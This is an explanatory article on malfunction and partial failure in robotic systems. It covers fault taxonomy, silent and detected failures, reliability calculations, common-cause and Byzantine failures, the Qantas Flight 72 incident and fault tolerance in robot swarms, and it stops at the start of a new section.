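# Malfunction and partial failure in large robotic systems

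## What faults, errors and failures are in a robot

A robot is a machine that senses its surroundings, computes a response and moves. Factory arms, warehouse vehicles, drones, walking machines and driverless cars are all robots, and all have parts that wear out, work loose or run faulty software. When one part goes wrong, the robot may keep moving. An arm with a bad elbow sensor, for example, can still swing, grip and lift, but in the wrong place. Engineers call this a partial failure, meaning that a part or robot has lost some of its functions while others still work. A partial failure can cause more trouble than a complete stop because the robot's movements still look normal.

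### The control loop

Nearly every robot repeats the same cycle many times a second. Sensors take measurements, and software uses them to estimate where the robot is, how its limbs are positioned and what is around it. Other software chooses an action, and a controller converts it into motor commands. The motors move the machine, which changes what the sensors measure next. *VAP* (Wan, Gan and colleagues, 2024) divides this cycle in a driverless car into sensing, perception (detecting and tracking objects), localization (working out the car's position on a map), planning and control.

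A fault can enter a robot's control loop at any point. *Enhancing Hardware Fault Tolerance in Machines with Reinforcement Learning Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2024) describes tests of two faults in a simulated arm. In the first, the shoulder sensor froze at −1.5 radians, so every later calculation of the hand's position started from a false reading. The second fault was in the mechanism that carries out commands. The elbow overshot each command by 0.05 radians, about three degrees, to imitate a gear with broken teeth.

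The effect of a fault depends on where it enters the system. Wan and colleagues flipped single bits in the processors running an open-source driving system and counted how often the final output changed. It changed 20.3%, 70.8% and 80.2% of the time for three programs near the motor end of the loop, while programs that process camera and laser data were much more robust. Sensor faults can do more damage than these bit flips, which last one computing cycle and spoil a tiny part of a large image. A bent camera mount, for example, spoils every image until someone straightens it.

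### From fault to failure

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines three terms that are often confused in everyday speech. A failure is an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is an incorrect part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error.

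In a robot arm that picks cups off a shelf, for example, an encoder clamped to the shoulder shaft measures the joint's angle. *Known encoder coupling errors*, a technical page from the industrial drive maker SEW-Eurodrive, lists slipping through insufficient friction as one way such a mounting can go wrong. If the clamp works loose and the encoder slips by three degrees, the loose clamp is the fault. The controller then has a joint angle that is three degrees off. This false angle is the error, and someone watching the arm would not notice it yet.

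When the arm reaches for a cup, the controller drives the shoulder until the encoder reading matches the target. The software records a position error of zero, but the joint is actually three degrees away from the target. A small angular error *δ*, in radians, shifts a hand at distance *r* from the joint by roughly *r* × *δ*. At 60 centimetres, three degrees shifts the hand by about three centimetres. The failure occurs when the gripper closes and misses the cup.

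Many errors never become failures. Avižienis and colleagues give two reasons: the system may have redundancy, a second way to obtain the measurement or perform the function, or the wrong part of the state may go unused until a correct value overwrites it. A robot's mechanical tolerance can also absorb small errors. *Screw Attention* (2026), a study of learned control for robot arms, cites a finding that the factory model of the widely used Franka arm places the hand 3.3 to 8.8 millimetres from its true position on average, equivalent to joint offsets of about 0.2 to 0.4 degrees. In the study's simulations, offsets of 0.25 and 0.5 degrees reduced the learned controller's performance by less than 2 points and a conventional controller's by up to 6. Larger offsets severely reduced the performance of both. Even a sound arm therefore always has a small position error, which becomes a failure only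 when it exceeds what the gripper and the task can tolerate.

Faults can also lie dormant, producing no error until conditions activate them. *RoboDx* (Dan, 2026) describes an example in simulated navigation software. One fault cut the heading gain, which sets how hard the robot steers back towards its route, to a tenth of its proper value. Another deleted a cap that slowed the robot while it turned. The low gain alone made the robot fail 6 of 21 test missions, the missing cap alone made it fail none, and the two together made it fail 16. After an AI coding agent repaired the gain, the robot passed every mission even though the cap was still missing. Passing a test therefore shows only that no fault became active during that test.

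The chain also repeats from one part to the next. The wrong reading is already a failure of the encoder, whose only service is to deliver angles, and it is an external fault for the controller that receives it. The missed grasp may in turn be a fault for a packing line that needs the cup. One can also trace the chain backwards, from the loose clamp to the technician who under-tightened it or the designer who chose a clamp. The definition includes the word "adjudged" because somebody has to decide where to stop tracing.

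Other documents define the terms differently. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) notes that standards disagree and follows ISO/IEC/IEEE 24765, in which an error can be a human mistake and a fault is how that error appears in software. This nearly reverses the 2004 order, which works better for robots. Batra, Pioldi and colleagues (2026) use the 2004 order in *RFM-HRI*, a study of hospital robots: the navigation system computes a wrong internal position (an error), and the robot bumps into a wall (a failure).

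### How much fails, and for how long

*Failing Gracefully* (Nguyen, Ghani and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulator that injects malfunctions into household robots, and its catalogue gives a fair idea of what can go wrong. It includes total loss of control over a joint and total loss of power. The other malfunctions are partial: a joint that moves through only some of its range, a motor with reduced strength, a gripper that holds too weakly, and a sensor that ignores part of its measuring range. Some malfunctions start suddenly and others develop gradually. The simulator can end a malfunction after a set time or leave it in place.

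Whether a failure is complete or partial depends on how much of the system one considers. If an elbow motor stops working, the motor has failed completely, but the arm has failed only partially. If that arm is one of twenty on a line, the line has lost very little of its capacity.

How long a fault lasts affects how easy it is to find. A permanent fault stays until someone repairs it, so a technician can usually find it by repeating the movement that went wrong. An intermittent fault comes and goes, so the same technician may miss it. For example, the loose clamp might slip only when the arm carries a full cup at speed, and hold when tested with an empty gripper. Avižienis and colleagues group passing physical disturbances with software faults that nobody can reliably reproduce, since both look alike from outside. They add that most faults left in large, complex software are elusive in this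 way, because activating them takes a rare combination of internal state and outside requests.

### The forms a failure can take

A fault in a clamp or a bit reaches the next part in the loop only as a wrong output, and an output can go wrong in only a few ways.

The first part may stop. This is usually obvious with a motor but may not be with a sensor, which can keep reporting the same value. Avižienis and colleagues count such constant output as a halt. SEW-Eurodrive lists a case in which an encoder signal freezes and no encoder error is reported. While the arm is at rest, the frozen reading is still correct.

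A part may instead drop some of its messages and deliver the rest. Nguyen and colleagues' simulator includes such dropouts in its sensors. The effect depends on the receiving software. If it fills each gap with the last value it received, it replaces the missing message with an old one and hides the gap.

Late answers do harm because they rely on out-of-date data. *Alpha* (2026), a fault-injection system for robot arms directed by a language model, imitates a lagging sensor by giving the planner a stored snapshot of the table instead of the current one. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence*, describe a robot that checks that a corridor is clear but sets off only after a person has stepped into it. The delay a robot can tolerate follows from simple mechanics. A vehicle at speed *v* that responds after a delay *t* and brakes at a deceleration *a* needs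 a distance of *vt* + *v*²/2*a* to stop. Wan and colleagues give figures for a real vehicle: 5.6 metres per second, a computing delay of 164 milliseconds and braking at 4 metres per second squared. It would travel 0.9 metres during the delay and 3.9 metres while braking, a total close to the 5 metres they state. Another half second of delay would add 2.8 metres.

A part can also deliver a wrong value on time. A sensor may drift, multiply every measurement by the wrong factor, or give wrong readings because its clamp is loose. Computers can produce wrong values too. Wan and colleagues warn that a corrupted control command could make a car accelerate when the software had decided to slow down. They consider such silent corruption worse than a program crash, because the system can restart a crashed program. Some parts fail in both value and timing, sending meaningless data at irregular intervals.

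Any of these may or may not raise an alarm. Avižienis and colleagues reserve "silent failure" for a part that delivers nothing. For robots, it is more useful to call any failure silent if it raises no alarm, whether the part has stopped without notice or is sending wrong data marked as valid. The loose encoder is silent in this sense. Diagnostic coverage is the rate of dangerous failures that automatic checks detect, divided by the rate of all dangerous failures.

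### When nothing is broken

The arm can still miss the cup when the clamp is tight, the encoder is accurate and the motors are strong. This can happen if the cup is clear glass and the software that locates objects in the camera image was trained on pictures of china cups. Safety engineers call this a functional insufficiency, which is a shortfall in what a system can recognise or do even though nothing in it is broken.

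Replacing the suspect part with a new one of the same design is a practical way to tell the two apart. A new encoder on a sound clamp fixes the first arm, but a new camera running the same software will still give the wrong position for the glass.

Not everyone makes this distinction. In *A Counterfactual Reasoning Framework for Fault Diagnosis in Robot Perception Systems*, Han, Taheri and colleagues (2025) treat a damaged sensor and a neural network that misclassifies unfamiliar objects as two kinds of perception fault. This suits their purpose because both feed false information to everything downstream. The 2004 scheme also covers the glass cup, since Avižienis and colleagues allow that a system may meet its specification and still fail its users. The fault then lies in the specification, and people may recognise it only after the event. But the distinction is worth keeping for anyone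 who has to repair or test robots, because a self-test that looks for damaged parts will always pass the second arm.

### Three kinds of large system

A robotic system can be large because one machine has many parts, because many robots work together, or because many robots rely on the same services. Faults spread differently in each case.

Within a single complex robot, a fault travels along the control loop. Yang and colleagues describe a hypothetical mobile robot whose camera mount shifts after a knock. The software then places an obstacle farther from the robot's path than it really is, and the planner chooses a route that passes too close. As the robot turns, the obstacle leaves the camera's view, so no new image can correct the estimate. A collision monitor that uses the same estimate approves the route. A separate proximity sensor might have caught the mistake if it covered the right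 area and reacted in time. Faults also spread through the robot's body. When a shoulder motor fails, the forearm drops, along with whatever the hand is holding.

A swarm is a group of robots that coordinate among themselves to do a shared job. A fault can spread from one robot to another through messages, and also through positions, because each robot adjusts its movements to those of its neighbours. Yang and colleagues note that communication delays can destabilise a formation or lead robots to inconsistent decisions even when every robot is in working order. A faulty robot may also send different information to different neighbours, which computer scientists call a Byzantine failure. This is hard to handle because the neighbours no longer agree on what the faulty robot has reported.

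In a fleet, such as a city's driverless taxis, each machine does its own work but depends on shared services like maps, dispatching and software updates. Taxis that never interact can therefore fail in the same way at the same time. Yang and colleagues give the example of several robots that develop the same fault after receiving the same defective update. They present this as a possibility and cite no recorded incident, though the mechanism is hard to dispute. This would be a common-cause failure, in which one cause disables several supposedly independent parts at once, and spare taxis would not help if they had received the same update.

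The categories overlap in practice. A driverless taxi, for example, is both a complex machine and a member of a fleet, so a fault can start in the taxi itself or come from the fleet.

### Misleading behaviour

The arm has now missed its cup once because of a loose encoder and once because of unfamiliar glass, and a worn elbow gear would have caused much the same miss. Someone watching from across the room sees one event with at least three possible causes. Behaviour is misleading when an observer, human or machine, would infer the wrong cause from it.

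*ACT* (2026) injected faults into a wheeled robot while a motor pressed its left and right bump sensors. When the fault was an error in the software that assigns signals to sensors, the robot registered inverted or duplicated bumps, although the sensors worked. A technician would naturally suspect a bad sensor, and acting on that suspicion would mean replacing a good part.

Automatic monitors can go wrong in the same way. *Modular Fault Diagnosis Framework for Complex Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024) describes a test in which the sensors failed. The localization software, which depends on them, also briefly showed an error because one of its checks reacted faster than the others. The framework then suppressed this secondary alarm. A monitor without information about which parts depend on which could have identified localization as the source of the fault.

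People also often interpret a robot's intended but unexpected actions as errors, according to *REX* (2024), a study of how robots might repair and explain their failures. The opposite mistake, taking a malfunction for an intended action, fits the definition equally well.

Whether a robot's behaviour misleads an observer depends on what information the observer has. An engineer with only the joint log would conclude that the arm with the loose encoder reached its target exactly, but a camera pointed at the arm would show that it missed. The diagnostic model in *AI Space Cortex* (2025), built for a robot arm in space-exploration research, includes both the joint sensor readings and the arm's position as measured by a camera.

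## Failures that are reported and failures that stay silent

The loose encoder in the cup-picking arm raised no alarm. If its cable had snapped instead, the controller would have lost the signal, stopped the arm and displayed a fault code, and a technician could have repaired the cable the same morning. Neither fault costs much to repair, but the silent one may spoil work for weeks before anyone looks for it. Before a machine goes into service, reliability engineers therefore try to predict which failures its automatic checks will report, which they will miss, and how often each will occur.

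### Listing what can go wrong

The usual method is failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), in which engineers list the ways each part of a machine can fail and trace what each failure would do to the rest of the machine. In *Safety in Numbers*, Winfield and Nembrini (2005) applied the method to a swarm of small wheeled robots that stay together by radio and gather around a beacon. They checked six faults that could affect a single robot, from a dead motor to a complete loss of power, against five things the swarm has to do, such as staying together and avoiding obstacles. Of the 30 combinations, 15 had no effect on the swarm, 9 had minor effects and 6 had serious effects. Total power loss, the worst fault for the individual robot, did the swarm no harm. The serious effects came from robots that could no longer travel but otherwise kept working.

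That analysis was qualitative. Engineers who need numbers attach a failure rate to every entry, as Northrop Grumman did for the LTN-101, a unit that calculates an airliner's speed, altitude and orientation. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau examined this analysis after one of the units sent out wrong data on Qantas Flight 72 in 2008, and its *In-flight upset* (2011) describes the procedure. The manufacturer split each module into its smallest working circuits, took the failure rate of each component from a US military handbook, and used its own service experience to divide that rate among the ways the component could fail. It then recorded the effect of each failure and the automatic test that would detect it. For the central processor module, the totals were 6.34 detected and 0.10 undetected failures per million flight hours.

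A failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) usually considers one failure at a time, and it can include only failures that somebody has thought of. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau notes that the FMEA for the LTN-101, an air data inertial reference unit, covered only hardware. It did not list the failure that occurred on Qantas Flight 72.

### Safe or dangerous, detected or undetected

A laser scanner inside a locked robot cell can open a relay that cuts the power to the motors if anyone gets in while the arm is running. A failure of this equipment is called safe if it cuts the power needlessly, and dangerous if it leaves the power on when somebody is inside. The first kind is safe only if a stopped machine can do no harm, which is true of most factory arms but not of a drone.

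An automatic check may catch either kind of failure or miss it. If the scanner's mirror stops turning, the scanner no longer covers the cell. This is dangerous, but a rotation check can detect it at once and cut the power. If the relay's contacts weld together, the scanner still works perfectly, but the power stays on whatever it detects. This failure is also dangerous, and it goes undetected unless another circuit monitors the contacts.

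Engineers write the rate of dangerous failures, λD, as the sum of a detected part and an undetected part:

λD = λDD + λDU

In these symbols, diagnostic coverage is λDD/λD. Safe failures divide in the same way, but they interrupt production rather than injure people, and the ratio excludes them. Suppose the scanner and relay together have 2×10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour, or about one in 57 years of continuous running, and welded contacts account for 2×10⁻⁷ of this. If automatic checks detect all the others, the coverage is 90%. Because the ratio uses failure rates, a check that detects one common failure can add more coverage than checks for a dozen rare ones.

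The LTN-101's manufacturer calculated a similar ratio over all failures, not only dangerous ones, and got 98.5% for the processor module and 93.5% for the whole unit. Such figures are design estimates that count only the failures on the analysts' list. An unlisted failure that escapes every check lowers the real coverage without changing the calculated figure.

### What automatic checks miss

In a self-test, a part exercises its own circuits and compares the result with a known answer. The LTN-101 checked its stored software for corruption at start-up and at intervals afterwards, and checked many of its output values against set limits. It also sent a dummy value of alternating ones and zeros along each output line and read it back. The ATSB points out that this exercised the transmitters and receivers but did not show whether the processor had handled the real data correctly. Every self-test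 leaves something unchecked. The encoder on the cup-picking arm would pass any test of its own electronics, because they are sound and the test would not cover the clamp. A test that runs only at start-up will also miss any later failure.

A heartbeat is a short message that a part sends at regular intervals to show that it is running. If several in a row fail to arrive, the receiver treats the sender as lost. This catches crashes, power cuts and broken cables, although the receiver cannot tell which has occurred. It misses any part that works badly but keeps transmitting on schedule. Winfield and Nembrini's robots use a regular "I am here" broadcast as a heartbeat. When a robot loses power, its broadcasts stop, and the others treat it as an obstacle and drive around it. But if only its motors fail, the others still receive its broadcasts, so they count it as a neighbour and try to stay near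 it.

A watchdog timer does a similar job inside one computer. It is a counter, usually in separate hardware, that restarts the processor or cuts the power when it reaches zero. Working software keeps resetting the counter, so the watchdog detects a program that hangs but not one that runs on time and produces wrong numbers. Programmers can accidentally weaken a watchdog by resetting it from a routine that keeps running after the main program has hung. The time limit also matters, since a robot hand moving at one metre per second can travel 20 centimetres before a watchdog with a 200-millisecond limit reacts.

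Heartbeats and watchdogs detect parts that have stopped. Catching a wrong value that arrives on time usually requires a second source to compare it with, and these comparisons produce false alarms.

### The chance that a safety function is dead when needed

Nobody should be in the locked cell while the arm is running, so the scanner may go for years without having to stop the arm. Welded contacts have no visible effect during that time. To find them, a technician runs a proof test of the whole function at regular intervals, for example by putting a test object in the cell and checking that the motors lose power. Engineers then calculate the average probability that the function will not work when someone needs it.

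Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Chapter 8. Calculation of PFD using RBD*, a set of lecture slides from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, derive this probability for parts with a constant failure rate. The chance that an undetected dangerous failure has occurred by time *t* after the last test is 1 − e^(−λDU·*t*). For small values this is very close to λDU·*t*. It therefore starts at zero after each test and climbs in a nearly straight line to λDU·*T* at the end of the test interval *T*. The average height of that line is

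λDU·*T*/2

The same result follows because a failure at a random moment stays hidden for half an interval on average.

A yearly test gives *T* = 8,760 hours. With 90% coverage, λDU is 2×10⁻⁷ per hour, and the average probability is about 8.8×10⁻⁴, or one in 1,140. With no automatic checks, all of λD would be undetected, and the probability would be ten times higher, at 8.8×10⁻³. Testing by hand every month, still without automatic checks, would lower it to 7.3×10⁻⁴, slightly better than automatic checks with a yearly test, but few factories would stop an arm that often.

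The formula leaves out detected failures because they typically last for hours rather than months. They would add about 1.4×10⁻⁵ if the arm kept running during an eight-hour repair, but they add nothing if the arm stops as soon as a check detects the failure.

Staff will learn little about these odds from experience. Lundteigen and Rausand calculate that a component with an undetected failure rate of 2×10⁻⁶ per hour, the same as the scanner's without its checks, passes about 56 yearly tests before it fails one. A site with 25 such components would find a failure only about once every two years. One would therefore expect a long record of passed tests from a mediocre system as well as from a good one.

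The calculation also assumes that the proof test finds every hidden failure. A test with a bulky object, for instance, would not reveal that a scanner had stopped detecting something as thin as a leg. The 61508 Association's *Fault Tolerant Systems* (2023) includes a term for failures that an incomplete test misses, and Lundteigen and Rausand's *Chapter 8. Calculation of PFD using PDS method* adds one for failures that occur independently of testing. If the yearly test finds 80% of the hidden failures and the rest remain until an overhaul after ten years, the average probability rises from 8.8×10⁻⁴ to about 2.5×10⁻³, and most of that comes from the 20% that the test misses.

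### A second channel and common-cause failure

The factory could install a second scanner with its own relay, so that either one can cut the power alone. The function then has two channels and is lost only when both are dead. If they fail independently, the chance that both are dead at time *t* is (λDU·*t*)², and its average over the interval is

(λDU·*T*)²/3

Squaring the single-channel average would give a denominator of 4 instead of 3. That result is too low because both channels are most likely to be dead just before the next test, so their failures tend to overlap. Testing them on different dates reduces the overlap. For the two scanners, the formula gives about 1×10⁻⁶, which is more than 850 times better than one scanner.

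Redundant channels can fail together from a single cause. A power surge could weld both relays, dust could cover both scanners, and a technician who misunderstands the manual will set both up wrongly. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Chapter 10. Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, say that these common-cause failures matter because they can cancel the benefit of redundancy. They credit the nuclear industry with leading the work on such failures, beginning with a reactor safety study of 1975.

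The standard beta-factor model assumes that a fixed share β of each channel's failures strikes every channel at once. In the calculation, this share acts like one extra component on which both channels depend, so it contributes

β·λDU·*T*/2

With β at 5%, common causes contribute 4.4×10⁻⁵ and independent double failures still contribute only about 1×10⁻⁶, so common causes account for about 98% of the total. The second scanner makes the function roughly 20 times more reliable instead of 850 times. A third scanner of the same type would hardly help, because it would reduce only the contribution from independent failures, which is already tiny. Replacing one scanner with a different kind of sensor, wired to a different make of relay, would probably help more, because it would reduce β.

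Lundteigen and Rausand's example follows the same pattern. In a three-channel system that needs any two channels to work, with an undetected failure rate of 1×10⁻⁶ per hour and a common-cause share of 10%, common causes produce about 87% of the risk.

The main uncertainty in these calculations is β. The result is almost proportional to β, but double failures are so rare that a single factory can hardly measure their share. A β of 2% would give the scanners about 1.8×10⁻⁵, and 10% would give 8.8×10⁻⁵. An engineer can therefore be confident that common causes dominate, but the total remains uncertain by a factor of five.

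Winfield and Nembrini state that a fully distributed robot swarm has no common-mode failure point. In their simplest formula, if each of *N* robots fails with probability *p*, the probability that all of them fail is *p* to the power *N*. For ten robots with *p* = 0.1, this is one in ten billion. They reject the formula because a swarm needs more than one working robot, but it also holds only if the robots fail independently. Their robots are identical, so one programming error could disable all of them. Winfield and Nembrini recognise design errors as a separate problem, and their failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) covers only random faults.

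### Functions in continuous use

The probability of failure on demand suits a safety function needed less than about once a year. A controller that limits an arm's speed beside a worker is in use all the time, and a dangerous failure may injure someone within seconds, long before the yearly test. Engineers therefore rate such functions by their average number of dangerous failures per hour. Rausand and Lundteigen's *Chapter 8. Calculation of PFH* lists machinery and railway signalling as typical uses. Industrial safety standards set limits on both measures.

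For a single channel, the test interval then no longer affects the calculation, and the rating equals the rate of undetected failures. At 2×10⁻⁷ per hour, a thousand robots running all year would have between one and two such failures. Automatic checks still help, but only if they detect the failure and stop the machine before it hurts anyone.

### Parts that send different values to different receivers

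All these calculations treat a part as either working or dead, so they leave out Byzantine failures, in which a faulty part sends different values to different receivers. A worn connector, for example, may produce a voltage that one computer reads as a one and another reads as a zero. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) named these faults by comparing such parts to treacherous generals in a Byzantine army.

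Suppose three robots, A, B and C, are carrying a long beam and must all turn the same way. A chooses the direction and sends it to B and C, which then tell each other what they received. In one case, A works properly and sends "left" to both, but C is faulty and tells B that it received "right". B should follow the working leader and turn left. In another case, A is faulty and sends "left" to B and "right" to C, which works properly and reports "right" to B. B has now received the same two messages as before, so the same program must again turn it left. By the same argument, C must always follow the message it receives directly from A, so it turns right. The two working robots then pull the beam in opposite directions. Lamport and colleagues warn that informal reasoning about such problems often goes wrong and refer readers to a rigorous proof of this result.

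A fourth robot, D, solves the problem. B, C and D each pass the message they received from A to the other two, and each then takes the majority of the three values it holds. If D is faulty, B still has two copies of "left", one from A and one through C. If A is faulty and sends three arbitrary messages, the other three pass them on accurately and end up with the same set of values, so they reach the same decision, provided they share a default for cases without a majority.

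In general, tolerating *f* faulty participants takes at least 3*f* + 1 participants in all. Suppose some method let 3*f* participants tolerate *f* faults. Three robots could then run it by each simulating *f* participants. One faulty robot would corrupt at most *f* of them, so the method would let three robots tolerate one faulty robot among them, which the beam example shows is impossible.

Lamport and colleagues show that requiring only approximate agreement, such as generals attacking within ten minutes of one another, does not reduce the number of participants needed. This matters for robots, which usually exchange measurements such as positions rather than simple orders. The number of messages also grows quickly. With their method, agreeing on one value takes 9 messages among four participants, which can tolerate one fault, and 156 among seven, which can tolerate two.

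Signatures that nobody can forge remove the limit, and Lamport and colleagues find a solution that uses them for any number of participants and faults. C would then need a message signed by A to claim that A had sent "right", and two conflicting signed messages would expose A as faulty. Their method for unsigned messages also assumes that every message arrives, that the receiver knows who sent it, and that a missing message can be detected. A swarm that communicates by radio will often lose messages, which violates the first assumption.

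A sensor can cause a similar disagreement even when it sends every computer the same signal. If its output jumps about, two computers that read it a few milliseconds apart will get different values. This happened in the flight computers of Qantas Flight 72.

### Qantas Flight 72

On 7 October 2008 an Airbus A330 with 303 passengers and 12 crew was flying from Singapore to Perth at 37,000 feet. Like a robot, an A330 has computers that read sensors and move control surfaces many times a second. Three LTN-101 units supplied its flight computers with data, including the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. A wing stalls if this angle becomes too large, so Airbus had programmed the computers to push the nose down in that case.

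At 04:40:26 Universal Time, unit 1 began to mix brief wrong values, or spikes, into its correct data. The ATSB concluded that the unit's processor was probably labelling the value of one quantity as another. In 88% of the spikes in Mach number, which measures speed relative to the speed of sound, the binary digits matched those of the altitude at the time. The first spike in angle of attack, 50.625 degrees, also fits this explanation. The binary form of an altitude of 37,000 feet includes the digits for 32,768 feet and 4,096 feet, which in an angle of attack stand for 45 degrees and 5.625 degrees.

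To guard against a faulty unit, the flight computers compared the angles of attack from the three units 25 times a second. If the value from unit 1 or unit 2 strayed too far from the middle value, they used the last good value for 1.2 seconds. If the deviation lasted for more than a second, they rejected the faulty unit's air data for the rest of the flight. At the end of the 1.2 seconds, however, the computers averaged the next values from units 1 and 2 without comparing them with the third. This did no harm if the spike had passed, but at 04:42:27 another spike was present 1.2 seconds after the start of the previous one. The computers averaged the false 50.6 degrees with the true 2.3 and got about 26.

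The flight control computers responded by moving the elevators, the tail surfaces that raise and lower the nose, by ten degrees. The aircraft pitched down sharply, and for about two seconds it did not respond to the captain's controls. People without seat belts hit the ceiling. A weaker dive followed less than three minutes later, and the crew diverted to Learmonth in Western Australia. At least 119 people were injured, 12 of them seriously.

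For most other quantities, the computers used the middle of the three values, which would have ignored the spike. Airbus treated angle of attack differently because sensors 2 and 3 sit close together on the right side of the fuselage, and both can be wrong in the same way when the aircraft slips sideways through the air. The middle value would then come from one of the two wrong sensors. Averaging sensors 1 and 2 protected the aircraft from this common-cause error, but it gave a single faulty unit more influence.

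The unit's own tests detected only part of the failure. It marked its inertial data, such as the aircraft's orientation, as invalid and displayed a fault message, but it sent the air data, including the angle of attack, as valid, so the crew received no instruction to switch off the air data part. The check on output limits ran before the processor mixed up the labels, and 50.6 degrees was within the permitted range anyway. Another check compared the angle of attack with the aircraft's pitch, but it relied on the inertial data, which the same failure had corrupted. Even if this check had worked, it would only have sent a message to the maintenance system.

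As a further safeguard, each flight computer had two separate channels that checked each other. Different teams had written the channels' software, which can protect against one team's coding mistakes, but both teams followed the same specification, so its gap was in both channels. The channels disagreed only because they read the spikes at slightly different moments. By the time the disagreement had lasted long enough to trigger a fault message, the aircraft was already diving.

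These events were consistent with the reliability figures. The manufacturer had calculated an undetected failure rate of 0.72×10⁻⁵ per flight hour, against a limit of 3×10⁻⁵. The ATSB knew of only three cases of this failure in over 128 million hours of unit operation, and only one had made an aircraft dive. The safety analyses, however, were incomplete. The unit's failure mode and effects analysis did not include repeated spikes. In its safety assessment, Airbus recognised that a false high angle of attack could cause a dive, but did not identify this way it could happen. Airbus had considered two units failing together and judged that extremely improbable, but a single faulty unit caused this dive.

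The same unit had failed in the same way in September 2006, producing false stall warnings over a period of 30 minutes with no reported effect on the aircraft's path. After the 2008 accident, Airbus issued a procedure for crews. When the failure occurred on another Qantas A330 that December, the crew switched off the air data from the faulty unit after 24 seconds of spikes. According to a safety notice from ATSB (2011), Airbus has since redesigned the calculation so that wrong data from any one unit cannot affect it. The investigators never established what triggered the failure. They found most explanations unlikely, including a software bug and radio interference, but could not rule out a high-energy particle from the atmosphere striking a chip.

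## Broken parts: a weak joint in one machine, a faulty robot in a swarm

On Qantas Flight 72, a part sent out wrong data. A part can also cause trouble by working too weakly. In a robot, this is often a worn motor, and people may not notice it for months because the controller compensates.

### How feedback hides a weak motor

When a joint of a robot arm falls short of its target angle, the controller commands more torque, or turning force, from the motor and typically keeps increasing the command until the measured angle matches the target. This is feedback control, and it requires no information about the motor's strength.

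Suppose the shoulder motor of the cup-picking arm wears until it delivers only 70% of the torque the controller commands. To lift the same cup, the controller must command 1/0.7, or about 1.43, times as much torque as before. It makes this adjustment within a fraction of a second, so the shoulder still reaches its target angle and the arm picks up the cup. The position log looks normal and, unlike with the loose clamp, the encoder readings are correct.

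The request can rise only as far as the motor's limit. A box that used to take 40% of the limit now takes 57%, and the arm still lifts it. A crate that used to take 75% would now take 107%, so the arm sags. If the 75% applied with the arm stretched out level, the arm sinks until it points about 21 degrees below the horizontal. The crate's turning force on the joint has then fallen to 70% of the old limit, which is the most the worn motor can hold. The arm can still manage the crate with its elbow bent and the crate close to its body. The machine may seem to an operator to be refusing certain jobs, because it handles every box but stops partway with some crates.

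Fast movements also expose the weakness. If holding a load takes half of a healthy motor's torque, the other half is free to accelerate it. The worn motor has only a fifth of the original torque to spare, so it can accelerate the load only 40% as hard. The arm lags on quick moves but looks normal on slow ones. Many controllers also add up the position error over time, and this sum keeps growing while a sagging arm hangs below its target. If someone then lifts the crate off, the arm may swing up past the target before the sum shrinks again. Programmers usually cap the sum to prevent this.

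The motor's power use gives an earlier warning than its position. *Anticipating Degradation* (O'Keeffe, 2025) builds this pattern into a simulation of small wheeled robots. Each motor has a condition score that starts at 1 and falls as dirt builds up. In the model, a healthy motor draws 75% of its maximum power. When its condition falls to 0.9, it draws 89%, but the robot's top speed has dropped by only about 1%. At 0.5, the motor draws almost all the power it can, and the top speed has halved. O'Keeffe chose the constants to give the curves this shape, so the figures illustrate the effect but are not measurements of it.

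A weak motor can raise power use, but so can a heavier load or cold grease. A technician can tell these causes apart by having the arm lift a known weight and comparing the motor current with a record from when the arm was new. Feedback also depends on an accurate sensor, as the loose encoder showed.

### Ten robots and a beacon

In a swarm, a robot's working transmitter can similarly hide the failure of its motors from the robots around it. Bjerknes and Winfield, in *On Fault Tolerance and Scalability of Swarm Robotic Systems*, tested the effect on ten e-pucks, small two-wheeled laboratory robots that had to travel together to an infrared beacon at the far end of an arena.

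No robot could do this alone, because its sensor detected only whether the beacon's light reached it, not where the light came from. Each robot drove forward and turned away from any neighbour that came too close. If 2.5 seconds passed without such a turn, it headed for the centre of the swarm, which it estimated from the infrared flashes that all the robots gave off 80 times a second. Robots in the beacon's light kept a slightly larger distance from their neighbours than robots in the shade of others. When a lit robot and a shaded one approached each other, the lit one turned away first. The lit robots were mostly at the front, so the group moved towards the beacon at about 12 centimetres a minute. Bjerknes and Winfield found that the swarm needed at least five robots to do this.

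They considered three failures. A robot that loses all power is only an obstacle, as in Winfield and Nembrini's earlier analysis. A robot whose infrared sensors fail may wander off, but in the trials the whole swarm still reached the beacon, though more slowly. The serious case is again a robot whose motors fail while its sensors and flashing emitters keep working.

A robot that stops moving but keeps flashing holds back the swarm. Its neighbours still detect its flashes and include it when they estimate the swarm's centre. As they drift towards the beacon, the stationary robot falls behind and shifts that estimate backwards, so they keep turning back.

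Bjerknes and Winfield measured how long the rest of the swarm took to leave the failed robots behind, which they call the self-repair time. They ran each case ten times.

| Failure in a swarm of ten | Mean self-repair time | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| No slowing effect (baseline for comparison) | 328 s | 174 s |
| One robot without power | 387 s | 132 s |
| Two robots without power | 453 s | 172 s |
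| One robot with dead motors only | 879 s | 417 s |
| Two robots with dead motors only | 1,279 s | none given |

One powerless robot added 59 seconds, which is well within the variation between runs and may be due to chance. With one robot whose motors had failed, the swarm took about 2.7 times as long as the baseline to reach the beacon, a difference too large to attribute to chance. With two such robots, the swarm reached the beacon in only six of the ten runs. The mean of 1,279 seconds presumably covers only those six runs, so it understates the harm. Even in the successful runs, up to three healthy robots stayed behind with the broken ones.

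*Exogenous Fault Detection in Swarm Robotic Systems* (Millard, 2016) uses Bjerknes's tracking data to describe a run that shows how the effects can combine. One robot's motors failed after 300 seconds, and two healthy robots broke away towards the beacon. Their shadow fell on the others and weakened the difference between lit and shaded robots that drives the group forward. By 600 seconds the two had drifted aside and the light reached the rest again, but the swarm was still stuck. By 1,100 seconds the group had escaped, except for one healthy robot that remained beside the broken one. Someone who saw only the middle of the run could easily have blamed the beacon or the two robots that left.

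### Whether more robots make a swarm safer

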